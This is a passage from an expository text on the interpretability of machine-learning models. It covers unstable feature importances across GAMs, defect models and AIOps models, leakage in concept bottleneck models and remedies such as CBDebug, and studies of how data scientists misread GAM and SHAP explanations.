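- Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds each curve from small trees and goes through the inputs in turn.
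- XGB also builds its curves from small trees, using the XGBoost software.
- Spline fits smooth curves.
- FLAM fits flat steps and penalises jumps between them.

Chang and colleagues also made a sparse version of EBM, called EBM-BF, which adds each new tree to whichever input reduces the error most.

On the COMPAS data, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, EBM-BF had an AUC of 0.745, Spline 0.743 and FLAM 0.742. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet race had almost no effect in EBM-BF and a clear effect in the other two models. The length-of-stay curve was flat in FLAM but rose steeply in Spline. Someone who trained only one of these models would have no reason to doubt its curves.

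EBM-BF can hide an effect because a strong input that correlates with race may absorb the information in race before the algorithm uses race itself. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM, its overall error rose by only 0.1%, so the other inputs could predict nearly as well without it. That fits their explanation, but the rise would also be small if race had little predictive value to begin with.

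A sparse model may lose more accuracy on small groups than it does overall. On census data used to predict income, the error of EBM-BF was 5% higher than EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". To find bias, Chang and colleagues therefore prefer dense models, which spread effects over more inputs, but they acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which model is causally more correct. Like ridge regression in the queue example, a dense model can attribute an effect to an input that has none.

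The type of curve a model fits also affects whether a reader can find a fault in the data. Chang and colleagues trained GAMs to predict deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients. One input was a ratio that measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually did not measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. In the EBM and FLAM models, risk drops sharply at 332, which gives a reader a good chance of finding the fault. Spline's smooth curve cannot drop so suddenly, and is instead distorted between 300 and 600, where it underestimates the risk. Spline's AUC was 0.828, against 0.834 for the other two, a difference too small to have alerted anyone to the problem.

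A sharp feature in a curve can also be an artifact of the model. In the same data, the EBM curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. They then replaced the real outcomes with outcomes simulated from a smooth Spline model. The tree-based GAMs still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, although the true curve now had neither. The age jumps in the pneumonia model, which Caruana and colleagues could not fully explain, also came from a tree-based GAM.

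### Changing the order of metrics in defect models

Software researchers use defect models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, and then read the models to learn what makes code buggy. The inputs are metrics such as lines of code and code complexity, which often correlate. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan (2018), in *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models*, examined 101 public defect datasets and found that 83 of them contained groups of correlated metrics strongly related to defects.

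They fitted a logistic regression to data from Eclipse 2.0, a programming tool, using five correlated metrics. They measured importance with a method called Type-I analysis of variance, which is the default in the statistics software R. It adds the metrics one at a time and credits each with the reduction in unexplained variation:

credit(mᵢ) = unexplained(m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁) − unexplained(m₁, …, mᵢ)

A metric at the front of the list therefore gets credit for everything it shares with the metrics behind it. Jiarpakdee and colleagues moved the total number of lines from first place to last and obtained these shares of importance:

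| Metric | Total lines first | Total lines last |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines of code | 97.55% | 1.75% |
| Lines of code in methods | 0.07% | 93.12% |
| Calls to other methods | 0.12% | 0% |
| Complexity | 2.23% | 4.58% |
| Nesting depth | 0.03% | 0.55% |

The AUC was 0.80 both times. Reordering the inputs of a logistic regression does not change its coefficients or predictions, so these are two contradictory interpretations of the same model.

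Type-II analysis avoids this dependence on order by crediting each metric only with what it adds after all the others. But a metric adds little once the metrics correlated with it are included. In the queue example, queue length and request rate would both score zero, even though queue length explains the delay completely. On the Eclipse data, adding 12 correlated metrics reduced the Type-II score for total lines by 95%, while the scores from random forests fell by 19% to 28%. Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2021) warn in *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers* that different importance methods are likely to rank the inputs differently even for the same model and data.

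### Retraining models of failing jobs and hard drives

Companies that run cloud services also interpret models to find out why jobs and machines fail. *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models* (Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional engineer whose model links job failures to a competing job from another team. Before asking that team to reschedule its work, the engineer retrains the model on the same data, and the competing job is no longer important in the new model.

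To see how often this might happen, Lyu and colleagues trained seven types of model to predict job failures on a Google cluster and hard-drive failures at the storage company Backblaze. They measured an input's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the model's performance fell. They had already removed highly correlated inputs, so the instability they found also has other sources.

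The importance rankings varied from run to run. Training a model on a different random sample of the data generally changed the rankings most, followed by a random search for the best settings. For some types of model, including decision trees, the rankings also varied because of randomness in the training procedure. When Lyu and colleagues fixed all three sources of randomness, every run produced the same ranking. Fixing the randomness makes a diagnosis repeatable but no more likely to be right. If a lasso run had identified request rate as the cause of the delay, fixing the randomness would produce that same result every time.

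More accurate models had more similar rankings, at least on the Google data. Lyu and colleagues grouped models by AUC and measured how similar the rankings were within each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.81 for the most accurate group and 0.47 to 0.53 for the others. They advise engineers to interpret only models with an AUC above 0.75 and not to choose a weaker model because it is easier to read. But the most accurate group consisted almost entirely of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and the similarity of these models may partly explain the similarity of their rankings. On the Backblaze data, where most models exceeded 0.75, similarity did not differ significantly between the two groups.

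Lyu and colleagues also compared ways of updating a model as new data arrive. Retraining on the whole history, or on the most recent half of it, gave rankings closer to those of earlier periods than combining many models that each covered a short period. Because nobody knew the real causes, they used the ranking from each period's most accurate model as the "ground truth". The comparison therefore measures how well the rankings match those of other models, and provides little evidence of whether they identify what made the jobs and drives fail.

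### What the remedies lose

Dropping correlated inputs is the usual remedy. Jiarpakdee and colleagues kept one metric from each group with correlations above 0.7, then removed any metric with a variance inflation factor above 5. Across 15 datasets, this reduced AUC and two other performance measures by less than 5 percentage points. Before this, one of the Type-II methods and one of the random-forest methods never ranked the same metric first. Afterwards, they did so in 47% of the datasets. The order of the metrics no longer affected which one ranked first, except with Type-I analysis, where it still did in 73% of the datasets.

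Some of this improvement is automatic, because the model cannot split credit among correlated metrics once only one of them is left. Removing the others also hides them from the reader as possible causes. If the engineer in the queue example drops queue length, request rate gets a coefficient of 2 and a VIF of 1 in every run, but it is still the wrong input.

The choice of which input to keep therefore matters. Automatic feature selection, which usually looks for the inputs that best predict the outcome, is unstable. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Treude (2018), in *AutoSpearman*, found that nine such techniques consistently chose only 6% to 41% of the metrics across different samples of the same data. Their own method ignores the outcome and keeps the metric that correlates least with metrics outside its group. It consistently chose a median of 69% of the metrics and reduced performance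 by 1 to 2 percentage points. But a metric's low correlation with other metrics is not evidence that it causes defects.

Another remedy is to keep the correlated inputs and treat them as a group. An engineer could call queue length and request rate "load" and report their combined coefficient, which can be estimated well from the logs even at ρ = 0.95. Caraker and colleagues do something similar by averaging the importance scores of many separately trained models. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of two inputs reverses less than 1% of the time, and that inputs with symmetric roles are tied. From a tie, the engineer can learn that load is the problem but not whether to limit requests or shorten the queue. Readers who take the tie to mean that both inputs matter equally will also be wrong about the server.

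The engineer can instead report the range of an input's importance across all the good models. A single best model can rank inputs very differently from the wider set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from one best tree with those from at least 10,000 near-best trees. The rank correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on one called "anneal" and −0.22 on one called "bank". Rankings from the best 100 trees matched the larger set much more closely, with correlations of 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64 on the same datasets, so a fairly small set may be enough.

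Comparing many models can also reveal inputs that can substitute for each other. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-best sparse models of simulated data with a correlation of 0.9. Input 599 appeared in place of input 600, but their similar importance scores suggested that they were nearly interchangeable. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard for this kind of comparison. It lists the top three inputs across a set of near-equal models, though the underlying software provides no importance scores for some complex models.

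In the queue example, if the engineer rules out negative coefficients, the range is 0 to 2 for both inputs. This accurately summarizes what the logs can show, but it does not help the engineer choose between the inputs. A range that includes zero means only that some good model does not use the input. Dismissing every such input would be a mistake, because it would exclude queue length, the real cause.

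A range of importance that excludes zero is stronger evidence, but it depends on which models count as good and which variables the data include. Donnelly and colleagues used data from the credit-scoring company FICO to study whether people repay a line of credit. A risk score from outside agencies was important in every near-best decision tree. They then asked how much an unmeasured variable, such as income, could change this result. The best tree was 71% accurate, and once they allowed for trees with 68% accuracy, the range for the risk score reached zero.

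Donnelly and colleagues' method widens the range to allow for unmeasured variables. In tests on four partly simulated datasets, the range contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But they supplied the true values of two quantities that describe how much the missing variables matter. An analyst with real data would have to guess these values, and a cautious guess makes the range wider. Finding every good model also takes a lot of computation, so they limited the tests to trees at most three levels deep and to seven or eight inputs.

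## How a labelled concept can carry information its label omits

In the queue example, request rate was the wrong cause, but the column labelled "request rate" did contain request rates. In a concept bottleneck model, a label may not fully describe the score it is attached to. The model computes its concept scores from the raw input, and a score can depend on things that the concept's name does not mention. An engineer who traces an error to the concept "wing" may therefore look for the fault in the wrong place.

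### From the input to the concepts to the answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder *g*, usually a large neural network, turns an input such as a photograph into a score for each concept. The final layer *f* computes the answer from those scores alone:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

If the final layer is a linear formula, an engineer can read its coefficients like those of any other. But the encoder is still opaque, so the engineer has to trust that each score measures what its name suggests.

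The training data give the true concepts *c* and the correct answer *y* for each input. The concept loss L꜀ measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the task loss Lᵧ measures how far the answers are from the correct ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, and the final layer separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
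- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the final layer then learns from the encoder's scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising λL꜀ + Lᵧ. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary neural network.

An engineer can intervene on the model while it is in use by correcting a concept's score, much like changing one setting in running software. If the model gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.2 for a bird that has one, the engineer sets the score to 1 and recomputes the final layer. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the incorrect score was a cause of the error.

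Some models store each score as a logit, an unbounded number that converts to a probability. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so the engineer needs a finite substitute. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that engineers usually insert the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

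### The same concept with two different scores

Suppose a model with one concept, "wing present", has to tell gulls from ducks. Both birds have wings, so the true concept is 1 in every photograph. But the encoder gives most gulls a score of 0.9 and most ducks 0.6, because the gulls usually appear against the sky and the ducks on water. The final layer computes

gull score = 20 × (wing − 0.75)

and answers "gull" if the result is positive.

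| Photograph | Wing score | Gull score | Answer | Answer after setting wing to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull against the sky | 0.9 | +3 | Gull | Gull |
| Duck on water | 0.6 | −3 | Duck | Gull |
| Duck against the sky | 0.9 | +3 | Gull | Gull |

A reader who counts any score above 0.5 as "present" sees the same concept in all three rows. The model gets the last duck wrong, and the formula attributes the error entirely to "wing". But the model correctly detected a wing, and better wing detection would not fix the error. The sky caused the error by raising the wing score. When a score carries information that its name does not describe, as the wing score does about the background, this is called leakage. Setting the score to its true value doesn't fix the answer for the last duck, and it makes the answer for the duck on water wrong too.

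Joint training can produce such scores because they reduce the total loss. Suppose half the photographs show gulls, half show ducks, and both losses are log losses. If every wing score were 1, the concept loss would be 0, but the final layer could do no better than chance, which gives a task loss of about 0.69. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 raise the concept loss to 0.31 and cut the task loss to 0.05. The total is lower than 0.69 for any λ below about 2.1.

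A larger λ does not necessarily stop the leakage. The encoder can use scores of 0.99 and 0.95, and the final layer can multiply the smaller difference by 150 instead of 20. The task loss stays the same but the concept loss is only 0.03, so leaking reduces the total loss until λ reaches about 21.

### Measuring leakage

One way to detect leakage is to compare the model with the best possible use of the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus

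Λ = max(0, accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts)

In the gull example, the best accuracy possible from the true concept alone is 50%, so a model that gets nearly every photograph right has a Λ of nearly 50 percentage points.

Kalampalikis and colleagues found a similar surplus on images of clothes. Their eight concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A linear classifier given the true concepts was 60% accurate, but a jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 91%. As they corrected more of the model's concepts, its accuracy fell to that of the linear classifier. Comparing accuracies this way can miss leakage when the concept list is complete. After they added concepts for the seasons, the true concepts gave 100% accuracy, so no model could do better, even if its concept scores carried extra information.

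Parisini and colleagues instead measure the extra information in each score. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer and I(ĉᵢ; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears when one knows the concept's score. In the gull example, the true concept reveals nothing about the answer, while the score almost settles it, so CTL is close to 1.

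The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It is positive if, for example, the scores for "wing colour" and "tail colour" track each other more closely than the true colours do.

These scores can reveal differences between models that are equally accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on simple images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. But when they replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. The second model also had higher CTL and ICL.

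They then compared the leakage scores of many models with the accuracy lost after correcting every concept. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. It was statistically significant on all eight datasets for CTL and on five for ICL. Both correlations were weakest on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. A low score therefore provides limited reassurance in a medical setting.

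CTL can also miss leakage. If a score loses information about its own concept and gains the same amount of information about something else, the two changes cancel out. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by estimating I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add about the answer once the true concepts are known. In tests on artificial data, their estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity and shows how hard it is to estimate.

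### Why the usual training does not prevent leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the standard design has no bottleneck. The concept loss rewards the encoder for making each score enough to predict its concept, but does not penalise other information in the score. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

They tested this by holding back some facts about each image and checking whether the model's internal scores revealed them. In a dataset of three-dimensional shape images, the scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, even though orientation was irrelevant to the task. On some datasets, correcting many concepts increased the model's errors. On a dataset of animal photographs where little information leaked, corrections worked about equally well for every type of model they compared.

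Parisini and colleagues identified several design choices that increase leakage, including a low λ and passing logits to the final layer. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but their logits differ by 1.65, so the final layer can easily distinguish them. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the encoded information about spread.

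A linear final layer can cause leakage too. When the answer depended non-linearly on the concepts, models with a linear final layer leaked more in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder distorted the concept scores to compensate for what the linear formula could not express. Engineers usually choose a linear layer because it is easy to read, but it can make the concepts less reliable.

Almudévar and colleagues add a further loss that pulls each score towards a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the gull example, this would push gulls and ducks towards the same wing score. On two sets of simple images, the strongest version of this loss completely removed the leaked information, but accuracy on one of them fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard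 the drop as a flaw, because it shows how much the earlier accuracy depended on information outside the concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage more directly by adding a version of CTL to the training loss.

Restricting scores to 0 or 1 would also prevent the wing score from separating gulls from ducks. Parisini and colleagues consider such models free of leakage if the encoder and the final layer are trained independently. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which 0-or-1 concepts still leaked, though less. The disagreement may come from how the models were trained, because a final layer trained on the encoder's own outputs can still use patterns in the encoder's mistakes.

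### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make these models useless for most real tasks. Concept lists are rarely complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales must either get that information some other way or make more mistakes.

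Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the model keeps all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Localisation means the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers the model gives after every concept has been set to its true value. This trains the final layer to give good answers from corrected concepts.

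The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. One model was trained with the new loss and had 500 unnamed values alongside the concepts. It was 73% accurate, compared with 48% for an independently trained model with only the concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to recognise a species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new loss, only two of the five matched.

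This shows that a leaky model can still respond to corrections, though Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some do not. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models reach their answers in similar ways. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26 points of extra accuracy must come largely from the unnamed values. If one of those values causes an error, the engineer cannot tell from the concepts what went wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers either, and is less accurate.

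Extra information hidden under the label "wing" misleads an engineer who is debugging the model. Giving that information its own channel at least lets the engineer see that something other than the named concepts influenced the answer. Kalampalikis and colleagues built a model with such a side channel and switched the channel off at random during training, so that the model would rely on it only when necessary. They also limited each class to a few relevant concepts. On the clothing images with the incomplete concept list, the model was 92% accurate with the side channel and 57% without it, slightly below the 60% possible from the true concepts. The channel's values varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts could not distinguish, and hardly at all for trousers, which they could identify. An engineer could use this variation to find out which concepts are missing.

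### When correcting only some concepts makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but an engineer who wants to know why a model failed will usually correct only one or two. Later in 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined this case in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that such partial corrections can do any amount of harm, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding.

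Suppose, for example, that a bird's species depends only on whether it has a hooked beak, and that an extra, unnamed value records whether the encoder has misjudged the beak. The final layer reverses the beak score whenever that value is on, so it always gets the species right. If an engineer corrects a wrong beak score, the extra value stays on, so the final layer reverses the corrected score and gets the species wrong. If the encoder misjudges the beak equally often in both species, this model satisfies both conditions for benign leakage.

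The proof contradicts the earlier paper less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on how the final layer uses the information. The experiments are a stronger challenge to the proposed loss. Verghese and colleagues trained models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average task loss at any stage before the last was higher than without corrections.

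With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the answers on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful along the way. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every increase in loss when one more concept is corrected:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The largest increase in loss also fell, on average, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both increases are small, and a single bad stage makes an order count as harmful, so 91.2% overstates the typical damage. But the loss is averaged over many photographs, and a correction that barely changes the average can still make the answer wrong for the photograph an engineer is investigating.

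Corrections did harm more often when the concepts left out more of what the task needed. Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting only some values creates combinations that the final layer was not trained on. This could happen even with a complete list of concepts, for instance if someone corrects a bird's wing colour but leaves a wrong tail colour that usually occurs with the old wing colour. A worse answer after a correction is therefore not good evidence that the original concept score was right. A better answer doesn't rule out leakage either, because Parisini and colleagues found that some leaky models respond well to corrections.

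### Removing an unwanted concept and retraining

Correcting a concept fixes only one answer, so a model that has learned to recognise seabirds by the beach behind them will make the same mistake on the next photograph. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a way to repair the model itself. It studies models that find or select their own concepts, so unwanted ones such as "beach" can appear explicitly in the list.

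A user first looks through the concepts, shown as words or as typical image patches, and marks those that should not affect the answer. The program deletes them from the model. It then retrains the model with a method called CBDebug:

1. It uses the original encoder to score every training image for the deleted concepts, so that the user does not have to label any images.
2. It gives more weight to images in which the deleted concepts and the class form an unusual combination.
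3. It blends pictures of the deleted concepts into some of the images with low weights and keeps their class labels, so that the background becomes a less reliable clue.

The weights work like the adjustment for a confounder. Suppose 100 photographs show 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 45 on land and 5 on water. If background and class were unrelated, there would be 25 photographs of each combination. Each photograph of a common combination therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and each photograph of a rare one gets a weight of 25/5, or 5. In the weighted data, the background no longer helps predict the class. CBDebug estimates such weights by training a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and classes from randomly shuffled pairs.

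Six people marked concepts in two types of model, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, on two datasets with known misleading backgrounds or contexts. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
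| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM had relied so heavily on the background that it made little use of other helpful concepts. Post-hoc CBM had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. After users removed concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", ordinary retraining produced a model that relied on "water" and "bamboo", which also describe the background. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described the birds.

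CBDebug had the best average in three of the four columns. In the Waterbirds test of Post-hoc CBM, the weights alone did slightly better, at 55.6%. Results in that test also varied between sessions by a standard deviation of 16 points, so the gain of 26 points is only a rough estimate. In another test, a language model chose the concepts to remove from a model that classified photographs of celebrities. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

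The method depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept. In these tests, the researchers knew the misleading pattern in advance and told users to look for concepts of that kind. Users also have to keep or remove a concept for the whole task, even though a concept such as water might be a misleading clue for one class and a useful one for another.

Leakage makes it harder for users to recognize which concepts to remove. If the background affects the answer through the wing score, a user who sees "wing" in the list has no reason to remove it. CBDebug may still help if the list also includes a concept such as "beach", because breaking the link between beaches and seabirds makes it less useful for the model to encode the background anywhere. If no concept in the list represents the background, the user has nothing to mark and the weights cannot correct for it.

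## How engineers misread transparent models

Like CBDebug, other uses of readable models depend on what the reader notices. Even when a reader can inspect a model and its explanation is exact, they may overlook a fault the explanation shows or draw a conclusion it does not support. Several experiments have measured how often data scientists and lay people make these mistakes, and a few have tested ways to prevent them.

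### Data scientists and planted faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census, which records people's age, education and job, and whether they earned more than $50,000. For example, data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, so the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

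Eleven data scientists each received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Six had a GAM and could read its curves. Five had SHAP, a post-hoc tool that uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the inputs. The SHAP group had a different model, made of many small trees and about as accurate as the GAM. They all then answered ten questions, six of them about the built-in problems. Any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish to test further, counted as finding the problem.

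| Problem | Subject of the question | Participants who found it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | How age relates to income | 4 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | How type of employer relates to income | 1 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | How each version relates to income | 3 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | How working hours relate to income | 3 |
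| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
| Only 20 wrong predictions to learn from | How to improve the model | 8 |

The participants did much better on the last two problems, perhaps partly because those problems led them to think about the model's weaknesses, while the other four were only about what the model showed. The problems also differed in difficulty, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

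Chang and colleagues thought the sharp drop in their intensive-care GAMs gave readers a good chance of finding the filled-in values. Here, seven of eleven participants missed a similar clue. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and still concluded that it "makes sense".

The participants missed most of the problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues had too few participants to compare the two tools, and they did not report separate counts for each. The study also had no group without a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

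The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw charts from either the GAM or SHAP. About half saw nonsensical versions, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

GAM users read values from the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. But both groups had trouble understanding what the values meant. When asked what the score on a chart's axis represented, only 2% to 6% described it accurately, depending on the type of chart. About half got it entirely wrong, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. In a GAM, the score is one contribution to a total that the model then converts into a probability, like the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

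The nonsensical charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable. GAM users were more sceptical of the model than SHAP users in this case, which favours GAMs. But the charts did not significantly change how many people voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated its readiness as low. One person who had seen the nonsensical SHAP charts wrote that the charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model".

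### Stopping at a good-enough answer

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. Its participants were 119 practitioners, including data scientists, engineers and researchers, who averaged just over three years' experience in machine learning. They worked with the same census data, with its filled-in ages and two versions of education, and answered five multiple-choice questions.

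The experiment compared ready-made explanations with ones that people had to produce themselves. One group of 25 received a model without explanatory charts. They could write code to explain it themselves, and optional hints gave them some code and links. Another 24 people received charts from a GAM, and 25 received charts from SHAP.

The researchers designed some of the wrong answers to look plausible. In one question, for example, participants saw how much each input had contributed to a prediction and had to say what the model had predicted. Adding up the contributions gave the correct answer, a high income, because the positive ones outweighed the negative ones. A low income was a plausible wrong answer because the intercept, the formula's starting value, was strongly negative.

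The table shows how the three groups did. The accuracy scores and the number of answers of each type determine the split between the two kinds of wrong answer.

| | No ready-made charts | GAM charts | SHAP charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the questions | 19.7 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% |
| Plausible wrong answers | 35% | 46% | 38% |
| Other wrong answers | 6% | 10% | 19% |

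People with ready-made charts took about a fifth to a quarter as long as people without them. Their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with the GAM and 17 points lower with SHAP, which is less than one extra mistake per person on the five questions. Both differences were statistically significant, but the GAM and SHAP groups did not differ significantly from each other. GAM users had been better at reading charts in the earlier survey, but that advantage disappeared when people had to draw conclusions about the data and the model.

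Kaur and colleagues attribute the mistakes to satisficing, which means stopping the search once an answer seems good enough. The GAM results fit this explanation well, because most of the additional mistakes were plausible answers. With SHAP, most of the additional mistakes were answers the researchers had not designed to be tempting. The charts may simply have confused some SHAP users.

Speed alone is weak evidence of satisficing, because the group without charts needed time to write code and its members' times varied greatly. That group also read more documentation, which may have helped them notice more. Everyone received a $25 gift card regardless of performance, and a larger reward for correct answers might have led people to check the charts more carefully.

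Two other groups used interactive tools that let them explore the model and change inputs. The researchers hoped this would encourage more careful thinking, but accuracy was only 41% with a GAM-based tool and 42% with a SHAP-based one. Participants took about as long as those using the static charts and found the task more demanding. One described the number of colours, words and controls as a burden.

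### When seeing the formula hides an error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a model's formula helps them notice when the model is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a linear formula.

In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions almost always showed people the same predictions. Any difference between these four groups therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group worked without a model.

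The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment and predicted a price that was much too high. People who could see the coefficients had enough information to work this out.

For ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula of a two-input pricing model were best at guessing the model's predictions. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people shown an eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. Participants would have estimated prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on these apartments.

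People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's too-high price for the apartment with three bathrooms than people who didn't. They also made larger errors on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, produced similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the unusual apartment. Consistent with this, people who saw all eight coefficients in the first two experiments did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

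Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In these experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price. Those who saw the formula guessed more accurately, so for the unusual apartment they started from a higher number. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. This experiment used only the two-input formula, and two coefficients are not much information, so the formula may have distracted people from the apartment without overloading them.

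The researchers measured how far people's estimates moved away from the model's price. They did not ask anyone to find the cause of the error, which an engineer debugging the formula would need to do.

### Trust in a model because it has an explanation

In the 2020 study, some data scientists trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to what the charts showed. One said a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another trusted the GAM tool more because displaying the model at all seemed very transparent.

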